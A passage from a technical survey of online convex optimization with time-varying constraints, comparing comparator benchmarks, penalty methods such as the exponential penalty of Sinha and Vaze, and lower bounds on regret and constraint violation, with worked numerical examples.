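*Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (Neely and Yu, 2017) uses the same comparators but also assumes Slater's condition, which requires that one action satisfy every rule by a fixed margin. This lowers the terminal violation to order $\sqrt{T}$, with regret still of order $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, reducing the average violation to 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds at this rate, compared with 100 million at the rate of Sun and colleagues.

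A margin is a natural assumption if the learner can always choose to use no power or spend no money. The obvious way to turn a bound on terminal violation into one on hard violation is to replace $g_t$ with its positive part, but this removes the margin because no action can then have a negative constraint value. The theorem of Sun and colleagues still holds after this replacement because it requires only common feasibility.

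If the rules are stochastic, Neely and Yu's algorithm also competes, on average, with every fixed action that satisfies the rule in expectation. If the losses are also drawn from a fixed distribution, it competes with any strategy that can use the full distribution but not future draws. The algorithm is the same in the adversarial case, but the guarantee there requires the smaller set of comparators.

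The disadvantage of the every-round comparator depends on what the rule is for. An agent under a prohibition has little reason to match an action that sometimes breaks it. Under a budget, a single strict round can make the benchmark much weaker. If the spending limit is 0.2 in one round out of a million and 0.8 in the rest, the best comparator spends 0.2 in every round. Castiglioni and colleagues argue that requiring a baseline to satisfy each constraint separately goes against the idea of a long-term constraint.

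### A comparator that satisfies the rule over every window

Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious Regret Minimization*, let the comparator break the rule in some rounds, as long as its constraint values sum to at most zero over every window of $S$ rounds. With $S = 1$ the comparator must satisfy the rule in every round, and with $S = T$ the benchmark is the one from 2009, so the impossibility result applies again. Liakopoulos and colleagues prove that regret and violation can both be sublinear whenever $S$ grows more slowly than $T$.

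In the two-block version of the 2009 game, the comparator offsets penalties in the first block with slack from the second. It cannot do this if it must meet the constraint over every window of 100 rounds, because many windows lie wholly inside the first block. The comparator must then limit row 1 to half of its mixture, so the learner no longer has to rely on later slack that may never come.

If the spending limit alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, a window of two rounds raises the amount the best comparator can spend from 0.2 to 0.5 per round, which is as much as the 2009 benchmark allows. Longer windows don't always allow more spending. With three rounds, some windows contain the limits 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, so the comparator can spend only 0.4 per round.

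### Learning to satisfy the rules when there are no losses

Sinha and Vaze use windows to study a problem with constraints but no losses, where the learner only has to keep its budget violation low. Their algorithm, unlike that of Liakopoulos and colleagues, does not need the window length $S$ as an input. Its violation bound is of order $\max(\sqrt{ST}, S)$, which equals $\sqrt{ST}$ because no window is longer than the run of $T$ rounds. Over a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the bound is 10,000 for windows of 100 rounds and 100,000 for windows of 10,000.

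The algorithm tracks the shortfall of an imaginary reserve,

$$Q_t = [\,Q_{t-1} + g_t(x_t)\,]_+,$$

whose largest value is the budget violation. It then runs an ordinary gradient method on the losses $2Q_t\,g_t(x)$, so a rule counts for more when the reserve is low. Squaring the definition shows that $Q_t^2 - Q_{t-1}^2 \le 2Q_t\,g_t(x_t)$. Adding this up, and comparing the learner with an action $x^*$ that satisfies the rule over every window, gives

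$$Q_T^2 \;\le\; 2\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q_t\, g_t(x^*) \;+\; \text{regret of the gradient method}.$$

The regret term is at most of order $Q\sqrt{T}$, where $Q$ is the largest shortfall so far. The values $g_t(x^*)$ in each window add up to at most zero, so a window would add nothing positive to the sum if $Q_t$ were constant within it. Constraint values lie between $-1$ and $1$, so $Q_t$ can change by at most $S$ within a window, and each window adds at most about $S^2$. The $T/S$ windows together add at most about $ST$, and an unfinished last window can add another $SQ$. Solving for $Q$ gives the stated bound.

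Losses can enter the same calculation with a weight $V$. For $V$ between $S$ and $T$, the regret is of order $ST/V + \sqrt{T}$ and the violation is of order $\sqrt{VT}$. The regret is sublinear if $V$ grows faster than $S$, and the violation is sublinear if $V$ grows more slowly than $T$. Both conditions can be met exactly when $S$ grows more slowly than $T$.

The usual way to handle several rules at once is to merge them into their maximum, but this can rule out actions that satisfy every rule. If one rule has the values $+1, -1, +1, -1$ for some action and another has $-1, +1, -1, +1$, the action satisfies both over every window of two rounds. But the maximum is $+1$ in every round, so the action violates the merged rule. Sinha and Vaze instead track a separate shortfall for each rule.

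They also drop feasibility altogether. Suppose that even the best fixed action has a budget violation of $P$, in units of the largest possible constraint value. The same algorithm, without knowing $P$, then has a violation of order

$$P^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}.$$

The exponents come from a similar calculation, using windows that appear only in the proof. Over a window of length $W$, the best action now contributes up to $QP$ from its own violations and $W^2$ from drift. The total over all windows is $T(QP/W + W)$, which is smallest at $W = \sqrt{QP}$. So $Q^2$ is at most of order $T\sqrt{QP}$, and solving for $Q$ gives the first term.

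This guarantee is much weaker than matching the best action. If the best action overspends by 1,000 over a million rounds, the learner's bound is of order 100,000. The bound is sublinear whenever $P$ is, so a learner facing slightly inconsistent rules can still bring its average violation to zero. However, the result does not limit how often the learner breaks a prohibition, because the bound is on budget violation.

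### Comparators that follow a budget plan

Windows can also make a benchmark more demanding, by letting the comparator change its behaviour from one window to the next. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) divides a run of $T$ rounds into separate windows of $w$ rounds. The comparator may use a different mixture of actions in each window if it stays within that window's share of the budget. The best achievable regret is of order $T/\sqrt{w} + \sqrt{wT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

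| Window length $w$ | $T/\sqrt{w}$ | $\sqrt{wT}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 31,623 | 63,246 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 |

The first term is the regret of a learner that has to start afresh in each of the $T/w$ windows, with regret of about $\sqrt{w}$ in each. The second arises because the comparator can move spending around within a window.

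The lower-bound proof in *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* uses a random walk. Each window has two halves, and the value of a unit of spending moves up or down by a small step $\varepsilon$ from each half to the next. The learner's best forecast of the future value is the current value, so it gains nothing on average by saving or spending early. The comparator knows both values and spends in the better half, which gains it about $w\varepsilon$ per window, or $T\varepsilon$ in total. The walk has to last for $T/w$ windows before it hits 0 or 1, which limits $\varepsilon$ to about $\sqrt{w/T}$, so the gain is of order $\sqrt{wT}$.

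*No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (2025) gives the learner a spending plan that sets the expected resource use in each round. The learner observes costs only after acting, but it can still achieve sublinear regret against baselines that follow the plan. Because the plan is set in advance, the learner does not have to guess whether later rounds will bring slack. However, someone has to supply a good plan, and the guarantees are better when it spreads the budget evenly.

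### A fraction of the original benchmark

Castiglioni and colleagues keep the 2009 benchmark but promise only part of its reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and constraint values between $-1$ and $1$. If some strategy satisfies every rule with margin $\rho$, their algorithm earns at least

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,\text{OPT} - \text{a term of order } \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho},$$

where OPT is the total reward of the best fixed strategy that satisfies the rules over the whole run. Terminal violation is also of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$, up to logarithmic factors.

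For $\rho = 0.25$, the fraction is $0.25/1.25$, or one fifth. If the best strategy earns 600,000 over a million rounds, the learner is guaranteed about 120,000, minus the error term. It may earn about 480,000 less than the best strategy, so its ordinary regret can still grow in proportion to $T$.

Stradi and colleagues explain where the fraction comes from. Take the safe strategy with margin $\rho$ and mix it with the best strategy, giving the best strategy a weight of $\rho/(1+\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.25$, the safe strategy gets a weight of 0.8 and the best one 0.2. In the worst round, the best strategy breaks a rule by 1, and the mixture's constraint value is at most

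$$0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.$$

The mixture therefore satisfies the rules in every round. Since rewards are never negative, it also earns at least one fifth of the best strategy's reward. So any algorithm, including that of Sun and colleagues, gets this fraction if it has sublinear regret against strategies that satisfy the rules in every round. Castiglioni and colleagues lower the rate of violation, cover non-convex functions, and handle both stochastic and adversarial rules with a single method.

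The algorithm starts with a play phase, in which one no-regret method chooses actions and another sets the penalty weights. It switches to a recovery phase if the accumulated violation becomes too large for the remaining rounds to repair. In recovery it ignores rewards and only builds slack, which it can do at a rate of about $\rho$ per round. With a margin of $\rho = 0.25$, 1,000 remaining rounds can make up for a violation of about 250. If rewards and rules are both stochastic, the algorithm almost certainly never enters the recovery phase.

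A small margin weakens the guarantee by shrinking the fraction, to one eleventh at $\rho = 0.1$ and less than 1% at $\rho = 0.01$, and by increasing the error term. In a run of a million rounds with $\rho = 0.01$, the fraction is worth at most about 9,900, but the error term is of order 100,000, so the guarantee is empty. The margin is also set by the worst round, so a safe strategy with plenty of slack in every other round still counts as having almost none.

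Even with a comfortable margin, the fraction can be a poor guide to achievable reward. If the limit alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, the margin is 0.2 and the best fixed spending level is 0.5. The fraction is one sixth, so the guarantee is about 0.083 per round, whereas competing with every-round comparators guarantees 0.2. The fraction also depends on where the reward scale starts, because adding a constant to every reward changes what a given fraction of the total means. The 2009 game has a margin of 1 and rewards from $-1$ to $1$. Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1, taking half of the benchmark and converting back gives a guarantee of 0 when the two columns are equally common. The convex hull of Mannor and colleagues gives 1/2.

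The learner also needs to know a lower bound on $\rho$. It can estimate one in about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds when the rules are stochastic, but not when they are adversarial, because the margin may be wide in the early rounds and narrow later. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that doesn't need this bound. The algorithm earns the fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of a stronger benchmark, the best sequence of actions. It never exceeds its budgets, and it violates other constraints, such as a minimum return on investment, by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$. However, the learner sees the reward and costs of every option before it chooses, and only future requests are uncertain, so the result does not cover a learner that discovers the rule by acting.

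### Guarantees that weaken as the rules change more

The fractional guarantee is the same one fifth whether the rules depart from a fixed distribution in only a few rounds or change all the time. Stradi and colleagues instead measure the departure and let the guarantee depend on it. For each rule, they find the single list of values, one per action, that is closest to the rule's expected values over the whole run. Their corruption $C$ is the distance between the expected values and this list, summed over actions and rounds, for the rule where that sum is largest. Changes in the losses do not count toward $C$.

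If the rules are stochastic, $C = 0$. If one action's expected value shifts by 1 in each of 50 rounds and nothing else changes, $C$ is at most 50. With exact feedback, regret and hard violation are both of order $\sqrt{T} + C$, up to logarithmic factors and a factor of $1/\rho$ on the corruption term $C$ in the regret. Regret is measured against the full 2009 benchmark.

The algorithm averages the rules it has seen, subtracts an allowance for chance error, and chooses among the strategies that this estimate permits. Corruption can distort the averages enough to exclude the best strategy. The proof therefore mixes the best strategy with the safe one again, but the best strategy's weight after $t$ rounds is now

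$$\alpha_t = \frac{\rho}{\rho + 2C/t}.$$

For $\rho = 0.25$ and $C = 1{,}000$, the weight is 1/2 after 8,000 rounds, about 0.91 after 80,000 and above 0.99 after a million. The fractional guarantee uses a weight of 0.2 in every round. The distortion fades here because a fixed amount of corruption has less effect on an average over more rounds. Summing the shortfall $1 - \alpha_t$ over all rounds gives a loss of order $(C/\rho)\log T$.

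The constants are large. With these values of $\rho$ and $C$, ten actions, one rule and a million rounds, the theorem bounds the regret by about 498,000 with probability 97%. Corruption accounts for about 159,000 of this. The bound on hard violation is about 89,000, or 0.09 per round. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm may do much better in practice, but the guarantee alone is weak at this horizon.

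With action-only feedback, the corruption term in the regret rises to $C\sqrt{T}$, while the violation stays at order $\sqrt{T} + C$. Regret is then sublinear only if $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. An estimate for an action now improves only when the learner takes that action, so the algorithm first tries every action about $\sqrt{T}$ times. Stradi and colleagues believe some such loss is unavoidable. They conjecture that with corruption of order $\sqrt{T}$, an algorithm that keeps violation at order $\sqrt{T}$ on one problem must have regret well above $\sqrt{T}$ on another.

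Corruption measures distance from a fixed distribution, so even a regular pattern can have high corruption. Suppose an agent can spend either 0 or 1, and the limit alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. Each action's constraint value is always 0.3 away from its average, so $C = 0.6T$ and the guarantee is vacuous. If a fair coin flip determines which of the two limits applies each round, $C = 0$. The window benchmark can handle the alternating limits because they balance out over two rounds.

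Other authors let the comparator change in every round and limit how fast the problem may change. Castiglioni and colleagues describe a 2017 result of this kind, in which regret is sublinear only if the comparator's total movement and the total change in the rules both grow more slowly than $T^{2/3}$. The result also assumes Slater's condition.

### Decision processes without a margin

In a constrained Markov decision process, unlike the problems so far, an action affects not only the current round but also the situation, or state, that the learner faces next. The learner commits to a policy for a whole episode, and $T$ counts episodes. Earlier algorithms that handled both stochastic and adversarial rules had regret and violation of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho^2$ under stochastic rules, or $T^{3/4}$ if there was no margin.

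In *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) achieve bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ under stochastic rules without any margin, even when slack in one episode cannot offset a violation in another. Their algorithm averages past observations of each rule. When accumulated violation grows beyond what chance would explain, it gives recent observations more weight so that its estimates can follow changing rules.

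Under adversarial rules, the same algorithm keeps terminal violation sublinear without requiring a margin. It also earns a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best reward available with no rules. The comparison can be with this unconstrained optimum, rather than the constrained one, because the mixing argument works for any strategy that breaks the rules by at most 1, even if it doesn't satisfy them in total. In a decision process, violations can add up over the steps of an episode, so $\rho$ needs a stricter definition that requires the safe policy to keep its margin at every step it might take. If no policy does so, the fraction is zero and only the bound on violation remains.

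*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) covers processes with a linear structure and exact feedback, where an adversary chooses both losses and rules in every episode. The algorithm needs no margin, and its regret and hard violation are both of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier methods that needed no margin were either computationally inefficient or had worse rates. The 2009 result still applies, because a decision process with a single state and one step per episode is an ordinary repeated game. Regret this low is therefore possible only against a comparator more restricted than a policy that satisfies the rules in total.

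## Penalty methods when one action satisfies every rule, 2012 to 2024

If one fixed action satisfies every round's rule and the learner sees each rule in full after acting, regret and hard violation can both be sublinear. Researchers took longer to work out how small the violation can be. Most of the progress came from changing how the penalty weight on the rule grows.

### From known rules to changing ones

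Penalties were first used to save computing time. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (Mahdavi, Jin and Yang, 2011; journal version 2012) studies a learner that knows a fixed set of rules in advance. The learner could obey them exactly by moving each forbidden action to the nearest permitted one, but this step, called projection, can take a lot of computation when the rules are complicated. To reduce that computation, the paper's method lets the learner break the rules in some rounds as long as it satisfies them in the long run.

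They prove that for any constant penalty weight, there are losses and a rule for which either the regret or the violation grows in proportion to $T$. Suppose the spending agent, whose loss is $-x$, faces the rule $0.05(x - 1/2) \le 0$. With a weight of 10, each unit of spending above 1/2 lowers the loss by 1 and adds only 0.5 in penalty, so the agent spends 1 in every round. A larger weight would handle this rule but not a flatter one. A very large weight also makes the combined loss steeper, which increases the regret of a gradient method.

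The algorithm of Mahdavi and colleagues adjusts the penalty weight during learning, raising it after violations. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and its terminal violation of order $T^{3/4}$. If the learner aims at a slightly stricter rule, with a margin of order $T^{-1/4}$, it can bring terminal violation to zero, but its regret rises to order $T^{3/4}$. This variant also requires that the constraint not be too flat near its boundary.

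Sun and colleagues later obtained the same pair of rates, $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{3/4}$, for rules that change arbitrarily. *Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) handles both fixed and changing rules with one algorithm and bounds hard violation. In each round the learner solves an optimization problem that combines the last loss, a penalty for breaking the last rule, and a term that keeps the new action close to the old one. The penalty weight has a minimum that rises over time, so violations are still penalized heavily after a long stretch without any.

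The penalty makes each new action nearly satisfy the previous round's rule. If the rule is fixed, total hard violation therefore stays below a constant however long the run is. If the rule changes, an action that satisfies the last rule may break the next one, and the bound rises to order $T^{3/4}$. When all slopes, the largest distance between actions and the algorithm's tuning parameter equal 1, the bounds are 4 for a fixed rule and $9.25\,T^{3/4}$ for changing rules, which is 9,250 over 10,000 rounds. Guo and colleagues called it an open question whether any algorithm could improve on $T^{3/4}$ without Slater's condition while keeping regret at order $\sqrt{T}$.

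### An exponential penalty

Sinha and Vaze settled the question in 2024 with a simpler algorithm. Their bounds depend on $D$, the largest distance between two actions, and $G$, a limit on the slope of every loss and constraint. Moving an action by a distance $r$ therefore changes its loss or constraint value by at most $Gr$. Since some action satisfies every rule and every action is within $D$ of it, a learner can never break a rule by more than $GD$ in one round.

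Each round runs as follows.

1. The learner takes action $x_t$ and sees $f_t$ and $g_t$.
2. It adds the new violation, in units of $2GD$, to a running total: $Q_t = Q_{t-1} + [g_t(x_t)]_+/(2GD)$, starting from $Q_0 = 0$.
3. It computes the penalty weight $\lambda_t = \gamma e^{\gamma Q_t}$, where $\gamma = 1/(2\sqrt{T})$.
4. It takes one gradient step on the combined loss
$$h_t(x) = \frac{f_t(x) + \lambda_t\,[g_t(x)]_+}{2GD}.$$
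If the step leads outside the set of available actions, the learner moves to the nearest point of that set.

The step size is $D/\sqrt{2}$ divided by the square root of the sum of all squared slopes so far, so the steps shrink as the learner meets steeper losses. This is a version of AdaGrad, a standard method.

The running total never falls, so slack in one round does not offset an earlier violation. The computation is also light, since each round takes two gradients and one projection onto the action set the learner knew from the start, which is often a simple shape such as a box.

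### One inequality for regret and violation

The proof tracks the quantity $\Phi(Q) = e^{\gamma Q} - 1$, whose slope at $Q_t$ is exactly the weight $\lambda_t$. Because $\Phi$ is convex, its increase in one round is at most its slope at the end of the round times the increase in $Q$:

$$\Phi(Q_t) - \Phi(Q_{t-1}) \;\le\; \lambda_t\,\frac{[g_t(x_t)]_+}{2GD}.$$

The right-hand side is the penalty part of $h_t(x_t)$. The comparator $x^*$ satisfies every rule, so its own penalty is zero. Adding the difference in losses to both sides and summing over all rounds gives

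$$\Phi(Q_T) + \frac{\text{Regret}_T}{2GD} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(h_t(x_t) - h_t(x^*)\big).$$

The sum on the right is the regret of an ordinary gradient method on ordinary losses, with no constraints left in the problem. For AdaGrad it is at most $\sqrt{2}\,D$ times the square root of the sum of squared slopes. The slope of $h_t$ is at most $(1+\lambda_t)/(2D)$, and $(1+\lambda_t)^2 \le 2(1+\lambda_t^2)$, so the regret of the gradient method is at most

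$$\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1+\lambda_t^2)} \;\le\; \sqrt{T} + \lambda_T\sqrt{T}.$$

The last step replaces every weight with the final one, which is the largest because $Q_t$ never falls. Since $\gamma\sqrt{T} = 1/2$, the term $\lambda_T\sqrt{T}$ equals $\tfrac12 e^{\gamma Q_T}$. Subtracting it from both sides leaves half of the exponential on the left:

$$\tfrac12 e^{\gamma Q_T} + \frac{\text{Regret}_T}{2GD} \;\le\; \sqrt{T} + 1.$$

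Both bounds follow from this line. The exponential is positive, so

$$\text{Regret}_T \le 2GD(\sqrt{T}+1).$$

For the violation, the worry is that regret may be very negative, which would leave room for a large exponential. But the learner cannot beat the comparator by more than $GD$ in a round, so $\text{Regret}_T/(2GD)$ is at least $-T/2$. Hence $\tfrac12 e^{\gamma Q_T}$ is at most $\sqrt{T} + 1 + T/2$, which is at most $1 + 2T$. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $2GD$ to return to the original units gives

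$$\text{Hard violation} \le 4GD\,\ln\!\big(2(1+2T)\big)\sqrt{T}.$$

The exponential $\Phi$ removes the old $T^{3/4}$ from the violation bound. Suppose the proof used $\Phi(Q) = Q^2$ instead, so that the penalty weight grew only in proportion to $Q$. Keeping regret at order $\sqrt{T}$ would require multiplying the losses by about $\sqrt{T}$. The possible saving of $T/2$ on the losses would become $T^{3/2}/2$, so $Q^2$ could reach order $T^{3/2}$ and the violation bound would again be of order $T^{3/4}$. With the exponential, the same saving enters the violation bound only through a logarithm.

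Sinha and Vaze nearly match the rates of Neely and Yu without assuming Slater's condition. This was surprising because Liakopoulos and colleagues had attributed the gap between their own rates and those of Neely and Yu to that condition. Sinha and Vaze also show that when actions have at least $T$ coordinates, no algorithm can bring both quantities below order $\sqrt{T}$.

Regret improves further if every loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola. A variant of the algorithm then has regret of order $\log T$ and hard violation of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. The violation falls to order $\log T$ unless the learner's total loss is lower than that of the best permitted action.

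### How long a run has to be

With $G = D = 1$, the bounds come out as follows. The largest possible violation is 1 per round.

| Rounds $T$ | Regret bound | Per round | Violation bound | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 0.22 | 240 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 0.07 | 1,049 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 202 | 0.02 | 4,240 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,002 | 0.002 | 60,800 | 0.06 |

For runs shorter than about 1,135 rounds, the violation bound is higher than the total violation of a learner that breaks every rule as badly as possible. At 10,000 rounds the bound still allows an average violation of 0.42, and this average falls to 0.01 only after about 60 million rounds. The regret bound is far stronger at every length in the table.

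A loose proof is only part of the explanation, because the algorithm is also slow to react. At $T = 10{,}000$ the penalty weight starts at 0.005 and doubles each time the total violation grows by about 277. If the spending agent now has the rule $x \le 1/2$ in every round and starts by spending 1, it overspends by 0.5 per round. An extra unit of spending gains 1 and adds a penalty of $\lambda_t$, so the agent keeps spending 1 until the weight reaches 1. This takes about 4,240 rounds, by which time the total violation is about 2,120, half the bound.

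Moving to 1/2 as soon as the limit was visible would have kept the total at 0.5, and the method of Guo and colleagues guarantees a total of at most 4 here. The exponential penalty is more useful when rules change. In that setting, its bound over a million rounds is 60,800, compared with about 292,500 for the earlier method.

The fraud experiment shows the same weakness. The network started from random weights and learned as the transactions arrived. The area under its curve of detected frauds against false alarms was about 0.92, where 1 is perfect. This is a good practical result, but the theorem does not explain it. The functions are not convex, and even if they were, the bound on total violation over 284,807 rounds would be about $29{,}800\,GD$. The total cannot exceed $492\,GD$ in any case, because only the 492 fraudulent transactions can produce a violation.

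Planning for a long run also weakens the guarantee early on, because the weight grows more slowly when $T$ is larger. In a run set up for a million rounds, the weight does not reach 1 until total violation is about 30,400, and the bound is uninformative for roughly the first 46,000 rounds. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, remove the need to know $T$ in advance. They let the growth rate $\gamma$ shrink as rounds pass and scale up the running total to compensate, so that the exponent $\gamma Q_t$ never falls. Regret and violation after any $t$ rounds are then of order $\sqrt{t}$, up to logarithmic factors in the violation. However, the logarithms and constants are large enough that, with $G = D = 1$, their violation bound drops below 1 per round only after about four million rounds.

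### One method for random and arbitrary rules

The proof needs a comparator whose penalty is zero in every round, but the usual comparator for stochastic rules only has to satisfy them on average. If a fair coin sets the spending limit at 0.2 or 0.8, spending 0.5 meets the limit on average but exceeds it by 0.3 half the time, so the positive part of its constraint value averages 0.15. A learner that penalizes positive parts would therefore penalize the action it should match.

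In June 2026, Yu and colleagues adapted the exponential penalty to this case without Slater's condition. Their algorithm adds up signed constraint values, so slack in one round can offset a violation in another. It computes each weight before adding the newest constraint value, which makes the weight independent of the current random rule. The comparator's weighted constraint value is therefore still at most zero on average.

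Signed values cause a new difficulty, because the running total can now fall. The earlier proof replaced every weight with the final one, and this fails if the weights peak in the middle of the run and then decline. Yu and colleagues therefore subtract a small correction $R_t$ from the running total in each round:

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + g_t(x_t) - R_t.$$

They choose $R_t$ so that its total effect on the inequality cancels the term of order $\sqrt{\sum_t \lambda_t^2}$. Total violation equals the final $Q$ plus the sum of the corrections, so the violation bound holds only if that sum is small enough, which the proof shows.

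The resulting expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, and expected terminal violation is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. Similar bounds hold with high probability, and the learner does not need to know $T$. This violation bound does not depend on the margin $\rho$, whereas an earlier method for stochastic rules had a bound of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$, which is a hundred times larger at a margin of 0.01 than at 1.

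The same method works for adversarial rules if it uses the positive parts of the constraint values instead of the signed values. It then gives hard violation of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ against comparators that satisfy every rule. The bound for stochastic rules lets slack in some rounds cancel violations in others, so it is better suited to rules that set a budget than to rules that prohibit something outright.

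### Trading regret for fewer violations

Some applications, such as autonomous driving, can tolerate higher losses, in fuel or travel time, in return for fewer safety violations. For these cases, Sinha and Vaze (2025), in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, give a method with a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is of order $\sqrt{dT} + T^\beta$ and hard violation is of order $d\,T^{1-\beta}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates of an action. Ignoring constants, logarithms and $d$, over a million rounds, raising $\beta$ from 1/2 to 3/4 increases regret from roughly 1,000 to roughly 30,000 and reduces violation from roughly 1,000 to roughly 30.

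| $\beta$ | Regret | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3/4 | 31,600 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 251,000 | 4 |

The improvement comes from a different regret bound for the underlying learner. Ordinary bounds grow with the steepness of the losses and the number of rounds, so a heavy penalty worsens them even if the comparator never incurs it. A small-loss bound depends instead on the comparator's total loss. If each ordinary loss lies between 0 and 1, the comparator's total combined loss is at most $T$ however large the weights become, because it incurs no penalties. The final weight now enters the main term of the bound only through its square root, so the penalty can grow much faster. With a growth rate of order $T^{\beta-1}$ instead of $1/(2\sqrt{T})$, a calculation like the earlier one gives the two new rates.

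Constants matter here too. With only two separate actions, a million rounds and $\beta = 3/4$, the steps of the proof give a violation bound of roughly 7,000 and a regret bound of roughly 87,000. The violation bound is still a large reduction, but it is far above 32.

For general convex functions the method is also very slow. It covers the action set with a grid of points about $1/T$ apart, treats each point as a separate action, and plays a weighted average of them. The number of points grows like $T^d$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $d$ the number of coordinates. With 10,000 rounds, there may be 400 million points for two coordinates and about eight trillion for three.

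Sinha and Vaze avoid the grid when the functions are smooth, meaning their slopes change gradually. The learner needs only one gradient step per round, and the bounds are of order $\sqrt{T} + T^\beta$ and $T^{1-\beta}$, again up to logarithmic factors. But the positive part of the constraint must also be smooth, which excludes many ordinary rules. For example, the overspend $[x - b_t]_+$ is flat up to the limit and then rises with slope 1, so it has a kink there. Squaring it removes the kink, but the guarantee then covers the sum of squared violations, in which small violations count for little. Converting back to ordinary hard violation gives a bound of order $T^{1-\beta/2}$, which is again $T^{3/4}$ at $\beta = 1/2$.

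## How much violation is unavoidable with exact feedback, 2024 to 2026

The exponential penalty keeps hard violation to order $\sqrt{T}\log T$, but another algorithm might do much better. If some action satisfies every rule and the learner sees each rule in full after acting, the smallest violation an algorithm can guarantee depends on $d$, the number of coordinates of an action. No algorithm can guarantee less than order $\sqrt{T}$ when $d$ is at least $T$. When $d = 1$, a simple algorithm keeps total violation below a constant. For $d$ between 1 and $T$, the proven upper and lower bounds are still far apart.

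### A new coordinate in every round

Sinha and Vaze also proved a lower bound in their 2024 paper on the penalty method. In their construction, each action has $d = T$ coordinates, each between 0 and $1/\sqrt{T}$, so any two actions are at most 1 apart. The rule in round $t$ restricts only coordinate $t$. A coin flip decides whether this coordinate must stay in the lowest or highest quarter of its range. The loss is the distance between the coordinate and the edge of the permitted quarter.

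The learner has to set coordinate $t$ before the coin flip, and earlier rounds contain no information about it. If it chooses the midpoint, it misses the permitted quarter by a quarter of the range either way. Moving toward one edge helps on one outcome and hurts equally on the other. The expected violation is therefore at least $1/(4\sqrt{T})$ per round, or $\sqrt{T}/4$ in total. (Sinha and Vaze use the slightly weaker figure $\sqrt{T}/8$.)

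The loss in each round is at least as large as the violation, so the learner's total loss is at least its total violation. A comparator that puts every coordinate on the edge of its permitted quarter breaks no rule and has zero loss. Regret and hard violation are therefore both at least $\sqrt{T}/4$ on some sequence. Over 10,000 rounds, this lower bound is 25, while the penalty method guarantees only that violation stays below 4,240.

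Exact feedback does not help here, because what the learner learns about coordinate $t$ never matters again. The argument therefore needs a fresh coordinate in every round. With only $d < T$ coordinates, the adversary runs out of fresh ones after $d$ rounds. It can return to an old coordinate, but common feasibility confines it to the part that earlier rules still permit. The construction then forces a violation of only $\sqrt{d}/4$, however long the run is.

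Regret must still grow, since even a learner without constraints has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, combine the two arguments by using half of the coordinates for each. This gives simultaneous lower bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ on regret and $\sqrt{d}$ on violation. They knew of no stronger lower bound that holds for all algorithms.

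### The rules alone are not the difficulty

If the learner only has to satisfy the rules, with no losses to minimize, the violation need not grow with $T$. Sinha and Vaze show this using an older problem, nested convex body chasing. A player sees a sequence of convex sets, each inside the one before, and must move into each set as it appears while keeping the total distance small. A known strategy is to move to each set's Steiner point, a kind of center, which keeps the total distance to order $\sqrt{d \log d}$.

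A learner can copy this player one round late: in round $t$, it takes the position the player held before the new rule appeared. The player's next position satisfies the rule, so the learner violates it by at most $G$ times the distance between the two positions, where $G$ again bounds the slope of every loss and constraint. Total violation is therefore at most of order $G\sqrt{d\log d}$. For rules alone, this nearly matches the lower bound of order $\sqrt{d}$.

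Losses make the problem harder. Vaze and Sinha (2025) point out in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation* that the permitted action with the lowest loss may lie near the boundary of the permitted set, so a learner that stays in the middle has no useful regret bound. But actions near the boundary are also the most likely to violate the next rule.

### Projecting onto everything still permitted

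Vaze and Sinha also prove that the penalty method can react so slowly that its violation reaches order $\sqrt{T}\log T$, even with one coordinate, one fixed loss and one fixed rule.

Their alternative makes the learner obey every rule it has already seen. Let $S_t$ be the set of actions that satisfy every rule up to and including round $t$. After each round, the learner takes an ordinary gradient step on the latest loss and then moves to the nearest point of $S_t$:

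$$x_{t+1} = \text{the point of } S_t \text{ nearest to } x_t - \eta_t \nabla f_t(x_t), \qquad \eta_t = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{t}}.$$

Here $D$ is the largest distance between two actions. The published version first projects onto $S_{t-1}$, but only to simplify one of the proofs.

The comparator satisfies every rule, so it belongs to every $S_t$, and moving to the nearest point of a convex set never takes the learner further from a point inside that set. The standard proof for gradient methods therefore carries over almost unchanged and gives regret of at most $1.5\,GD\sqrt{T}$.

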